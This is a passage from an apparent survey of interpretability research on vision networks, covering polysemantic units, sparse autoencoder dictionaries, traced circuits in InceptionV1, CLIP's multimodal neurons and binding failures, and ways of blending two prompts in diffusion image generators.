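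The 100 pixels that lie on neither cats nor cars are a good place to look next. If they show owls and binoculars, the unit probably responds to paired round spots, and the investigator can test this with photographs of cats with closed eyes and cars seen from the side. Finding no common pattern is weaker evidence that the unit mixes unrelated things, because people may not notice the pattern. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) cite Nick Cammarata's argument that units which look polysemantic often detect a single coherent pattern. They treat the set of inputs that activate a unit as a concept in its own right, so a unit is polysemantic only relative to human vocabulary. If they are right, Mu and Andreas's 31% is an upper limit on the share of units that mix unrelated things, at least among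 units whose labels capture everything they respond to.

Gupta and Kumar (2025) have tried to automate the decision in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*. They cluster the images that most activate a unit, then multiply three quantities to get an index, each calibrated against chance: how well separated the clusters are, how well they match labelled categories, and how different their meanings are according to CLIP. In a ResNet-50, the index was much higher in later layers. But a detector of vertical rails could also get a high value, because cradles, buses and fire escapes would form separate clusters with different names.

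*PURE* (2024) instead traces which units in earlier layers cause a unit to respond to each image, and splits the unit if different images depend on different earlier units. In one case it separated a unit for dogs and mazes into a dog feature and a maze feature. This addresses the question more directly, because a detector of rails should depend on much the same earlier units whether the rails belong to a cradle or a bus.

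### How a sparse autoencoder splits a mixed unit

If features are directions, an investigator can search for the directions themselves. A sparse autoencoder does this with two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(Eh + c)

ĥ = Dz + b

The encoder multiplies the embedding h by a matrix of weights E, adds a list of constants c, and replaces negative results with zero, which is what ReLU means. The result z is a list of coefficients, usually many times longer than h. The decoder rebuilds the embedding as ĥ. Each column of D is a direction, called a dictionary entry, and the decoder adds up the entries in the proportions that z gives, plus a constant b. Training adjusts E, D, c and b to minimise

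‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt embedding. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the sum of the coefficients, and λ sets its weight. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) also uses a version called TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients for each input.

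A small example shows how the penalty splits a mixed unit. Suppose a layer has three units, where the first responds to cats and cars, the second only to cats and the third only to cars. A cat gives h = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a car gives h = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Suppose also that every dictionary entry has length 1, so that training can't shrink the coefficients by lengthening the entries. If each entry matches one unit, rebuilding the cat takes coefficients of 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4. An entry that points along (0.6, 0.8, 0) rebuilds the cat with a single coefficient of 1. The penalty is therefore lower with one entry for cats and another for cars, and the first unit's output becomes 0.6 times the sum of their coefficients.

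The same penalty can also combine things that the network represents separately. Suppose the network has two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for dumbbells and one for arms, and every photograph of one also shows the other. With separate entries, each photograph needs two coefficients of 1, which add up to 2. With a single entry of length 1 halfway between the two directions, it needs one coefficient of 1.41. The autoencoder then learns a "dumbbell with arm" entry, although the network has no such feature. A composite category found in a dictionary should therefore be tested with photographs of each part alone, just like one found in a unit, to check that the network itself combines the parts and not just the autoencoder.

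### What the dictionaries contain

Olson and colleagues trained autoencoders on all 40 layers of a version of DINOv2, an image encoder that learned from photographs without labels. They looked for autoencoder entries that respond to exactly the ImageNet classes in some broader category of WordNet, which arranges nouns in a hierarchy. Of 491,520 entries, 479 covered more than 99% of the classes in the smallest category that contained everything they responded to. Six of the same number of random directions met this threshold, and none of the encoder's 61,440 original units did. One late layer had entries for whales, woodwind instruments, warships, and sharks together with rays.

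The contrast with random directions is strong evidence that the dictionary captures real structure in the embeddings. But the 479 entries are only about one in a thousand, and the measure provides little information about the rest. Its value is also perfect for any entry that responds to a single class, and low for an otherwise coherent entry that responds to one class outside the category.

Other entries have no ready human name. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, built a dictionary of 32,000 entries for a smaller DINOv2 model, whose embedding of each image patch has 768 numbers. Each patch could use at most eight entries, but the rebuilt embeddings captured over 88% of the variation in the originals. For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three entries that contributed most to recognising the animal was what they call an "Elsewhere" concept. It responds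 all over the image except on the animal, and it stops responding when they mask the animal out. A heat map of such an entry would make it look as if the network recognises rabbits by the grass around them, but the response depends on the rabbit.

Parts of this dictionary don't fit the linear representation hypothesis well. The strict form of the hypothesis predicts many more features than dimensions, nearly perpendicular directions, and only a few features active at a time. Fel and colleagues found clusters of similar directions and pairs of opposite ones, such as those for white shirts and black shirts. Three entries were active across the whole dataset and encoded whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

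One proposal is that a patch's embedding is a sum of weighted averages of prototypes, with one average for each group of prototypes, such as animals, colours or textures. The weights in each average are never negative and add up to 1. For a patch showing a rabbit, the averages might be close to the rabbit prototype among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures. Attention in transformers produces sums of this kind, because each head computes a weighted average of information from the patches and the layer adds up the heads' results.

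The proposal resembles psychologists' prototype theories, and it changes what an investigator should look for. Under the linear hypothesis, moving an embedding along the rabbit direction always makes it more rabbit-like. Under the mixture hypothesis, this works only until the embedding reaches the prototype, after which it leaves the region where real embeddings lie. Fel and colleagues found that ten prototypes per image rebuilt the patches at least as accurately as the sparse autoencoder did. They call their evidence preliminary because other arrangements could produce the same patterns. The comparison also favors the prototypes, since they are chosen for a single image while the autoencoder uses one dictionary for all images.

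They also proved that if the hypothesis is true, the embeddings from one layer don't generally determine the prototypes, because different sets of prototypes can produce exactly the same collection of embeddings. To learn whether a network had one prototype for cats and cars or two, an investigator would then also need evidence from earlier layers.

### Checking a dictionary entry

Researchers use the word "monosemantic" for a unit or entry with a single meaning, but they don't agree on how to test for it. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria in current use: the entry responds to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a particular concept, has a short description in words, plays a single causal role in the network, or resists splitting into smaller parts. An entry can meet one criterion and fail another. The paper argues that an entry is monosemantic if and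 only if it corresponds to a single variable that makes a causal difference in the network's computation, and splitting it further does not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

The measurements also give conflicting results. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapt a test from research on language models. They divide each image into a grid of 16 squares, and a vision-language model describes each square in words. A language model takes the descriptions of five images that strongly excite an entry, along with the entry's response in each square, and proposes an explanation of what the entry detects. It then uses only this explanation and descriptions of new images to predict the entry's responses in five other images that strongly excite it and five random ones. The entry's automated interpretability score is the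 correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

In a user study, people did the same task for two entries, which most of them identified as branches and water. The language model's scores for individual images correlated with theirs at 0.62. This supports the method only weakly, because the correlation is based on 14 images and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

Chiaburu and colleagues then trained 27 autoencoders, one for each combination of three designs, three image encoders and three collections of photographs. All of them rebuilt the embeddings well, capturing between 89% and 99% of the variation, but their average interpretability scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The score did not correlate strongly with any standard metric, including one that measures the similarity among the images that activate an entry. The standard metrics mostly did not correlate with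 one another either. Only three pairs had correlations stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations were in the opposite direction from what was expected.

A good value on one metric is therefore no reason to expect a good value on another. But this comparison uses averages for whole autoencoders, so the metrics might still agree about individual entries. A low interpretability score may also reflect vague descriptions of the squares rather than a confusing entry.

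A high score for how well an explanation predicts an entry's responses wouldn't rule out a mixture either. If an entry responded to both cat faces and car fronts, the explanation "cat faces and car fronts" would predict its responses very well. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) measures how much an explanation improves predictions over an uninformative guess, using images with low, medium and high responses, and states that even a high score on this measure is not enough to prove that an entry has one meaning.

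### Changing the image or the embedding

Interventions can show which part of an image causes a response. They matter most in transformers, which pass information between patches, so an entry may respond at one patch because of something in another. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced responses in a CLIP model back to the input. One entry, which they named "Despair", responded most strongly on an empty patch of floor. Spilled pills elsewhere in the picture caused the response, but only if the picture also contained a frowning face.

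The researchers tested their tracing method by adding patches of the original image to a blank one, starting with those the method ranked as most important. The entry's response recovered faster this way than when they started with the patches where it responded most strongly. They also inspected 100 entries in each layer by hand. In layer 22, about 14% responded in different parts of the image from those that caused the response.

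"Despair" is a better candidate for a composite category than the cat-and-car unit, because it responds only when the pills and the face appear together, while a unit that mixes two features responds to either one alone. But the earlier caution about autoencoders still applies, and a few pictures can't show how consistently the entry behaves.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, change an entry's strength and look at the resulting picture. If the entry has direction w and coefficient z in a patch, they replace the patch's embedding h with h + (γ − 1)zw. Setting γ to 0 removes the entry, and a value above 1 strengthens it. A separate decoder then turns the altered embeddings back into an image. This let them distinguish an entry for the presence of a pattern from one for its density, although both responded to nearly the same photographs and regions.

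GPT-5.6-Terra, a vision-language model, predicted which of two new photographs would activate an entry more strongly, as a test of how much the altered pictures help. For entries from a DINOv3 encoder and photographs of birds, its accuracy was 66.3% when given images with strong responses, and 68.2% when also given the altered pictures. Adding images with low responses instead raised accuracy to 73.0%, and all three kinds together gave 74.8%. On ImageNet, adding the altered pictures to the other two kinds slightly lowered accuracy, from 76.9% to 76.2%. So the altered pictures help a little with fine distinctions, but ordinary photographs with low responses help more. Some of the changes in the altered pictures may also come from the decoder, which is itself a trained network.

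A dictionary entry should also reappear when the autoencoder is retrained from a new random start. Ordinary sparse autoencoders often produce different entries from one run to the next. Fel and colleagues prevented much of this variation by requiring every entry to be a weighted average of real embeddings, which keeps the entries within the range of what the network produces. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that across 40 combinations of dataset, model and autoencoder, more stable entries also tended to be more monosemantic, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Stability is a useful filter, but it can't rule out a joint entry for dumbbells and arms, because every run uses the same photographs, in which the two appear together.

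### Freiesleben's objection and the case for directions

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben questions whether single units hold human concepts at all. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), he argues that networks' success at recognising objects does not show that they have learned the concepts people use for the task, or that they store those concepts in their units, though both are commonly inferred from it. A network could correctly separate sweaters from shoes by their shapes, by details such as pleats and laces, by a texture that people ignore, or by a background that happens to differ between the two sets of photographs. He takes the success of networks reused for new tasks as a sign that they learn some general concepts, and adversarial examples as a sign that some of these are not human ones.

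Freiesleben holds that part of a network represents a concept only if it responds to instances of the concept and removing or altering it takes away or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. He finds the evidence for units weak on both counts. The best overlap scores that Bau and colleagues illustrate are around 0.3, and their threshold for counting a unit as a detector is very low, at 0.04. In one ResNet, 37 units count as detectors for aeroplanes. When Bau's group removed units in later work, performance on the affected classes fell by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Other experiments found that networks trained to have less selective units can perform just as well or better.

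Researchers who look for directions can accept much of this. Freiesleben reports that individual units overlap only partly with a concept, that several units respond to it, and that removing one does little damage. These results are what we would expect if a network spreads a feature over many units. Olson and colleagues also found 479 entries where the original units had none, which suggests that investigators had been measuring the wrong thing.

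Zhang and colleagues add evidence that an entry can help define a precise category even if it also responds to other things. They trained autoencoders on DINOv3 embeddings of ten ImageNet classes and used F1 to measure how well entries picked out each class. F1 penalises both missed members and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. For the tench, a fish, F1 was 0.446 with the best single entry and 0.768 when they required five entries to respond at once.

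Freiesleben leaves room for this reply, since his objection concerns single units and he urges researchers to study distributed representations. He discusses TCAV, a method that fits a line separating the embeddings of images with a concept from those without it, then tests whether moving along the resulting direction changes the network's answers. Its developers used it to find that a classifier relied on red to recognise fire engines. Freiesleben counts this as evidence that networks learn some human concepts, but warns that if basketballs are the only orange things in the example images, a "basketball" direction may represent orange instead.

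Even given this reply, we still can't infer from a network's success that it has human concepts. The "Elsewhere" entries contribute to accurate classification from DINOv2's embeddings, but no person would list them as part of what a rabbit is. Most tests of dictionary entries also address only Freiesleben's first requirement, because they check what activates an entry, not what the network uses it for.

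His second requirement suggests a test of the cat-and-car unit. An investigator could find separate directions for cats and cars in the unit's layer, subtract the cat direction from the embeddings, and run the rest of the network. If the network stops recognising cats but still recognises cars, it can use the two separately, and the unit merely stores both. If every attempt to remove one also damages the other by about the same amount, the case for a composite category becomes much stronger.

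## Tracing how a classifier assembles a category from parts

Removing a direction shows whether later layers depend on it, but not how the earlier layers produced it. To find that out, researchers examine the weights between one layer and the next. If units in the earlier layer respond to wheels and windows, their weights into a later unit show which parts count towards that unit's category and where in the image each part has to be. Olah (2020) points out in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that nobody can understand a weight without understanding the units it connects, so this method only works for units that someone has already interpreted.

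### Weights as a recipe

A convolutional unit has a small grid of weights, five by five for example, for each unit that feeds into it. A response from the earlier unit raises the later unit's output if the weight at that position is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues read the weights of InceptionV1 this way in *Zoom In* (2020). They call a group of features and the weights that connect them a circuit.

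The simplest circuit that Olah and colleagues describe detects curves. A unit in an early layer responds to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, and much of its input comes from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. When the researchers displayed the weights from one of those detectors as a grid, the positive weights formed a curve. The later unit responds to short pieces that run in the right direction at each point along its curve. Connections from detectors of pieces that bend the opposite way have negative weights.

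A few layers further on, one unit detects cars. It combines windows, car bodies and wheels, with windows expected at the top of the region it covers and wheels at the bottom. A toy version needs only a sum and a threshold. Let each part count as 1 if it is present in the right place and 0 if it is not:

car = max(0, windows + body + wheels − 2)

The unit outputs 1 when all three parts are present and 0 when only two are, so it computes an "and". It also outputs 0 for an upside-down car, because the windows and wheels are in the wrong places. But real responses are not limited to 0 and 1, so a real "and" is never strict. If the wheels alone produced a response of 3, the unit would output 1, the same as for a complete car.

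The constant matters as much as the weights. In the dumbbell example, a unit might give the metal a weight of 1 and the arm a weight of 0.5.

| Photograph | Weighted sum | Output if the constant is −0.8 | Output if the constant is −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dumbbell alone | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| dumbbell with arm | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| arm alone | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With the first constant, a dumbbell alone is enough, though an arm helps. With the second, the unit requires both. A computed image would probably show an arm in either case, since the arm raises the output, but the trace can show whether the arm is required.

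### Dog heads, and cars stored among dogs

An "or" appears in the circuit for dog heads. InceptionV1 has many units for recognising dogs. Over three layers, it has separate units for heads that face left and heads that face right, and each set inhibits the other. Units in the next layer then respond to both, which makes them indifferent to the direction of the head. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". In toy form:

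head = max(0, left − right) + max(0, right − left)

The output is 1 for a head facing either way. If the evidence for both directions is equally strong, the two parts cancel and the output is 0, so the combination is closer to "one or the other, but not both" than to an ordinary "or".

The weights suggest that the network responds to parts in a particular arrangement, though training could have produced a cruder unit that responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Units for a head with a neck, for example, receive positive input from the head only on the side where it belongs. But some more direct connections bypass the left and right units, and the essay leaves to later work the obvious test of editing the weights to see whether the output changes as predicted.

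An "or" can join two views of one thing, as it does here, or two unrelated things such as cat faces and car fronts. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so a unit's input weights alone cannot show whether it represents a category. The car circuit provides better evidence because Olah and colleagues traced it into later layers as well as earlier ones. In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, and no unit there detects cars as purely as the car detector did. Olah and colleagues interpret this as superposition.

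The cat-and-car unit from the previous section lies in a later layer than the pure car detector, so the network had already separated cars from everything else before that layer. This makes it more likely that the unit merely stores two features. But the trace doesn't follow the car feature all the way to that unit, so the removal test is still worth doing.

### Recipes that include words

The parts in these circuits are all visible. In CLIP, which learned from photographs and their captions, a category can also include drawings, written words and loose associations. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examines the last convolutional layer of several CLIP image encoders. One unit responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of him, spiders, and an image of the word "spider". In 2005, neuroscientists reported similar human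 neurons that respond to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. A comparable unit in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but not to drawings or text.

More than 90% of the images that very strongly excite CLIP's Donald Trump unit are related to him, but the unit also responds weakly to people he has worked with, such as Mike Pence. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of units rather than a dedicated one. Of 50 randomly sampled units, Goh's team judged 76% to be interpretable and another 18% to be polysemantic. Some polysemantic units respond to things linked only by similar spelling, such as Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The researchers could not rule out coincidence, but a network that can recognise written words might form composite categories through spelling.

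CLIP also has recipes that connect image units to words. To find the recipe for an emotion, Goh and colleagues took the text embedding of a sentence such as "I am feeling bored" and calculated how much each image unit would add to its match with a picture. They then kept the few units that best distinguished one emotion from the others:

- bored = relaxed + grumpy
- surprised = celebration + shock
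- intimate = soft smile + heart − sick

To check the sums, the researchers ran the encoder on a blank image, artificially raised the response of the top unit in each sum, and confirmed that the match with the emotion word rose. The sums are tidier than the network because the researchers removed some units by hand. A sum also doesn't need all its parts to be present, since a grumpy face alone raises the match with "bored". Most people would find some of the units plainly wrong. The sum for "pressured" includes a unit for Asian culture, and the sum for "confident" includes a unit for overweight people.

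Written words count towards these categories, so adding text to an object can change how CLIP classifies it. In the best-known example, shown in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod after someone stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on it. To test these typographic attacks systematically, Goh's team pasted a word at eight fixed places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which changed about 8% of the pixels. The word "trash" made the classifier choose "waste container" 95.4% of the time, "shark" produced "great white shark" 62.2% of the time, and "meow" produced "Siamese cat" 46.5% of the time.

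The embedding may still represent the apple. The classifier had to choose one class from a list, and the list has no class for an apple with a note on it. When the team pasted the word "pizza" over a chihuahua, pizza received a probability of 83.7%, but "Chihuahua" still came third. The attack shows that an object's name can affect the classification more than the object itself, in a category where people would distinguish the two.

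The attack rates are for a CLIP model from 2021 and may not hold for current encoders. The units are not unique to CLIP, though. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, 2023) reports similar ones in language models that were trained only on text and then given images.

Reading weights is harder in newer encoders, most of which are vision transformers. Their attention recalculates for each image how much each patch contributes to the others, so no fixed grid of weights connects a wheel feature to a car feature. Researchers usually look for features in these networks with sparse autoencoders. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) did this at every layer and at many points in training. Early in training, the layer in which a feature was easiest to detect often changed, more often to an earlier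 layer than to a deeper one, before settling. These results show in which layer to look for a part, but not what the network builds from it.

### Which property belongs to which object

The car detector can require wheels below windows because its weights vary by position. CLIP has to match a whole photograph with a whole caption, so its last step reduces the map of responses to a single embedding. This makes it hard to keep track of which property belongs to which object, a problem called binding.

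Suppose an encoder gives each property a number (red 3, blue 2, cube 5, sphere 1) and adds the numbers for the properties in a scene. A red cube with a blue sphere gives 3 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 11, and a blue cube with a red sphere also gives 11. The sum includes all four properties but doesn't show which color belongs to which shape. If the encoder multiplies within each object before adding, the first scene gives 3×5 + 2×1 = 17 and the second gives 2×5 + 3×1 = 13.

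CLIP often behaves as if it only added up the features in an image, without tracking which object each one belongs to. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes an image with a red square and a green circle. Given the text "a green square", CLIP split its attention between the two shapes, each of which matches half of the description. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) found that when an object is black, white or grey and the background is coloured, CLIP tends to give the object the colour of the background.

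Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested CLIP on computer-generated scenes of two objects. For each scene, CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the objects' properties swapped. It chose correctly 56%, 51% and 50% of the time on three datasets, compared with 50% for guessing.

They then left out the captions and tested each encoder separately. For every type of object, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the object's colour or other property from the finished embedding. They tested each probe on combinations it had not seen. The probes were right 95% to 99% of the time from image embeddings and at least 99% of the time from text embeddings.

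Koishigarina and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 12% or 25%, but that baseline is too low. A probe that could detect which two colours were present, but not which object had which, would be right half the time. A better baseline is an encoder that they trained only to register which properties were present. Probes on its image embeddings reached 66%, against 96% for CLIP on the same dataset, so CLIP's embeddings contain information about binding.

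### Whether the information is missing or unused

*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues that an embedding space like CLIP's cannot record which object in an image has which colour. Its proof starts from properties that such a space ought to have, such as placing a red car closer to a black car than to a different object. A colour can then move an object's embedding only slightly. From these conditions, the paper derives that swapping the colours of two objects in an image must leave the image's embedding unchanged.

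If that held for CLIP, the two scenes would have identical embeddings and no probe could have told them apart. Lo (2026) also answers the argument mathematically in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*. He proves that an encoder can satisfy all of the conditions, as he formulates them, and still bind correctly, so any proof of impossibility needs a further assumption.

The strongest evidence that CLIP has the information but fails to use it is a repair that leaves both encoders unchanged. Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied every text embedding by a single matrix trained on correct and swapped captions. This linear step can only rearrange information already in the embeddings, yet it raised accuracy from 58% to 95% on held-out scenes from one dataset. The repair was less effective outside simple scenes. On SugarCrepe, a benchmark of real photographs, it raised accuracy on swapped captions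 from 62% to 74%. It also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying single objects.

Both encoders store the pairings, but in different directions, so the text encoder alone is not at fault. The cosine similarities between the weights of the image probes and the text probes were only 0.09 to 0.20 (1 would mean the same direction). The matrix raised them to between 0.65 and 0.78.

In crowded scenes, some of the information does appear to be missing. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define binding information as

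I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

where O is the list of objects present, Z is the embedding, and H measures uncertainty in bits. The formula gives the amount by which the embedding reduces uncertainty about which objects are in the scene. Their images contained 18 objects out of 64 possible combinations of colour and shape, with 39.9 bits of uncertainty. They tested DINOv2, which gives one embedding for each patch and a summary embedding for the whole image. Linear probes recovered 14% of the information from the summary, and a small neural network recovered 48.5%. From the patch embeddings, a probe recovered 92%.

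How many pairings a probe can recover depends on which part of the network it reads and how many objects are in the scene. With two objects, CLIP's single embedding keeps nearly all the pairings. With 18, DINOv2's summary seems to lose about half of them, although its patches still hold most. These are different encoders, and a stronger probe might recover more from the summary. Huang and colleagues also note that a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information.

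### When compositional structure appears

According to Lo, one reason CLIP's two encoders never learned to agree on pairings is that doing so barely lowers the training loss. The wrong captions in training almost never contain the same words as the right one in a different order. He proves that, in a simplified version of this training with one wrong caption at a time, correct binding can lower the loss by at most 0.69p plus a tiny term, where p is the share of wrong captions with exactly the same words as the right one. If p is 1 in 10,000, the loss falls by at most about 0.00007.

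He also compared the embeddings of captions and their swapped versions in 18 text encoders. Placing paraphrases close together limits how far apart a caption and its swap can be, but every encoder separated them by only 25% to 35% of that limit. NegCLIP, which had the highest percentage, was trained on swapped captions.

Another explanation is that encoders may represent a single object as a simple sum of its properties. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) separately varied the amount of training data and the variety of property combinations in it. Networks learned to recognise new combinations when the training combinations were more varied, but not when only the amount of data increased. With more varied combinations, the embeddings also became sums of one part for each property. A follow-up, *Compositional Generalization Requires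 Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), proves that under standard training and certain requirements for generalisation, embeddings must have this form, with the parts for different properties perpendicular. CLIP, SigLIP and DINO only partly have this structure, and encoders with more of it handle unseen combinations better.

When a scene contains several objects, a sum of their properties doesn't record which properties belong to which object, as in the toy example. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found that CLIP's embedding of a scene is approximately a sum of vectors for whole objects, with one vector for the red cube and another for the blue sphere. Subtracting one object's vector and adding another's gave an embedding that behaved like that of the altered scene. When they subtracted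 the vectors of both objects, a probe's accuracy at identifying the objects fell from 96% to 1%.

However, CLIP does not seem to build the vector for "red cube" from "red" and "cube" by any general rule. The researchers trained small networks to predict CLIP's embeddings from a list of the properties in each scene. For objects that were not in the networks' training data, the predicted image embeddings usually contained the right properties but identified the right objects less than 20% of the time. If CLIP's image and text encoders each learned their pairings case by case, their embeddings of new pairings would be unlikely to match.

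They then trained pairs of encoders from scratch on artificial scenes and tested them only on unseen objects. With 400 possible objects, the encoders had to see about half of them before they could bind new ones reliably. With 2,500 or more, 30% to 40% was enough. A formula that multiplied properties predicted the successful encoders' embeddings well, but one that only added them did not. The main experiments used lists of symbols instead of pictures, so they show that a pair of encoders can learn to bind, but not how much varied data CLIP would need.

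Matching words with individual image patches may help a model with spatial relations more than with attributes. *BindCLIP* (2026) describes a model that pairs each word with particular patches. When the researchers scrambled the pairing but kept the total weight of each word and patch, accuracy fell by 4.7 to 14.3 points on four kinds of test about spatial relations and by at most 2.6 points on the other four, including one about attributes.

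### What a traced circuit proves

A probe shows that information is present, whereas a circuit is a claim about how the network computes something, which anyone with the weights can test. In a demanding test of the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues set the weights by hand, following their own account of the circuit, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals. Their account was therefore enough to reproduce most of what the units do. The test doesn't rule out a rare second cause, and the trained network had many small weights that nobody had explained. The displayed weights are also simplified, because they often combine two steps of the network and ignore the threshold between them.

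Tracing is much harder when units are polysemantic, which is also when it is most needed to check a suspected composite category. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between their meanings. An investigator can trace directions instead of units, but the result then depends on having found the right directions.

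A circuit also covers only part of a category. López-Rubio (2020), in *Throwing light on black boxes*, notes that several units in a network typically learn slightly different versions of the same category, so the circuit behind one car detector does not account for everything the network treats as a car. The same circuit also may not appear in other networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four network designs, but they call their evidence for shared circuits anecdotal, and it covers only simple features.

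Some categories may have no readable parts. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that CLIP could often identify San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood, from the researchers' own photographs. They looked for a San Francisco unit but did not find one, and the category did not break down into units for "California" and "city" either.

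## Making a hybrid of two categories with a generative network

A circuit shows how a network builds a category it already has. Most hybrids aren't among those categories, so someone has to make them by giving a generator two categories at once. BigGAN, which Google trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, made this easy. It turns random noise into a picture, and a list of numbers called the class vector determines whether the noise becomes a dog or a flower. A user can average two of these vectors. AI Weirdness' *Welcome to latent space* (2019) averaged "saluki", a breed of dog, with "daisy" and got "dogflowers", for which ImageNet has no class. In November 2018, Joel Simon had announced a website for mixing classes this way. Its visitors "bred" new pictures from existing ones and shared them, according to Simon's *Ganbreeder.app*. AI Weirdness' *What is the opposite of guacamole* followed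 a straight line from "horse cart" to "great grey owl", along which the carts gradually grew feathers and owl faces.

BigGAN's users could mix only the classes on its list. DALL·E, which OpenAI presented in January 2021, removed that limit by generating pictures from written descriptions. Its best-known hybrids came from the phrase "an armchair in the shape of an avocado". BBC News' *AI draws dog-walking baby radish in a tutu* reported that experts found the results impressive but patchy. For each description, OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) displayed the 32 pictures that CLIP ranked highest out of 512, so the published examples were among the network's best. When a description named several objects, DALL·E tended to mix up their colours, and rewording the description without changing its meaning often produced no correct pictures.

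### Where two prompts can meet

Most later work uses diffusion models, which offer several places to combine two prompts. In *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Olearo, Longari and colleagues (2025) compared four of them in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open generator from 2022, without retraining it. The generator's text encoder is a version of CLIP, and its denoising network works on a compressed version of the picture, over 25 steps in these experiments. The first half of the denoising network, called the encoder, shrinks this representation. A narrow middle part, the bottleneck, passes it to the decoder, which enlarges it again. Seven blocks use the text embedding: three in the encoder, one in the bottleneck and three in the decoder. In the formulas below, p₁ and p₂ are the embeddings of the two prompts.

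Averaging mixes the embeddings before denoising starts:

p = αp₁ + (1 − α)p₂

The network then uses p at every step, as if it came from an ordinary prompt. If p₁ is "cat" and p₂ is "lion", an α of 0.3 gives 30% cat and 70% lion, so the lion should dominate. (A remark in the paper reverses this.) The midpoint between two embeddings may not correspond to a hybrid, because the encoder only produces embeddings of real text and the midpoint may not be close to any of them. Some of Olearo and colleagues' mixtures of a corgi and a duck came out as almost pure corgi or pure duck.

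Switching uses one prompt for the first m steps and the other for the rest:

embedding at step k = p₁ if k ≤ m, and p₂ if k > m

This works because a diffusion model settles the overall shapes in a picture before the fine detail. Noise hides fine detail more than broad shapes. Suppose the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 1. Averaged over a block of 16 by 16 pixels, the random errors largely cancel, leaving noise with a standard deviation of only 1/16. A large dark body can therefore be visible through noise that hides its whiskers. In the early steps, which use the first prompt, the network can estimate little more than the layout and outline. By the time the noise is weak enough for fur or scales to show, each step makes only small changes, so the second prompt mostly affects surface texture. When Olearo and colleagues switched from "lion" to "cat", the picture kept the lion's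 overall shape and gained the finer details of a cat.

The best moment to switch depends on the pair of prompts. If they lead to very different pictures, an early switch can erase the first category and a late one can leave out most of the second. After a switch from "tea" to "pot", the picture still showed mainly tea. A late switch can also produce flat colours and simplified shapes, like a cartoon, which Olearo and colleagues saw with no other method. They think this happens when the network can't turn the existing picture into the new category and removes fine detail instead.

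Alternating changes the prompt at every step:

embedding at step k = p₁ if k is even, and p₂ if k is odd

Giving one prompt more of the steps, such as 60%, shifts the result towards it.

Splitting gives different prompts to different parts of the denoising network at every step:

embedding in a block = p₁ in the encoder and bottleneck, and p₂ in the decoder

The picture usually keeps the form of the first category and takes surface details from the second. Splitting the seven blocks between the Leaning Tower of Pisa and Big Ben produced a round, tilted tower with a clock face. Olearo and colleagues tried every split and chose this one by eye, though some pairs came out better with an earlier or later one.

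### Which hybrids people preferred

Olearo and colleagues then asked 100 people aged 19 to 25 to rank the four methods' pictures for 22 pairs of prompts. The participants knew the two prompts but not which method had produced each picture. The table gives each method's average rank, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). If people had no preference among the methods, each would average 2.5.

| Kind of pair | Example | Averaging | Switching | Alternating | Splitting |
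|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | lion, cat | 2.24 | 2.23 | 2.54 | 2.99 |
| Different classes | turtle, broccoli | 2.76 | 2.27 | 2.35 | 2.62 |
| Compound words | tea, pot | 2.79 | 2.36 | 2.48 | 2.38 |
| Subject and painting | portrait of a man, *Guernica* | 3.23 | 2.52 | 1.82 | 2.43 |
| Two landmarks | Leaning Tower of Pisa, Big Ben | 2.90 | 2.20 | 2.38 | 2.52 |
| All pairs | | 2.75 | 2.32 | 2.33 | 2.60 |

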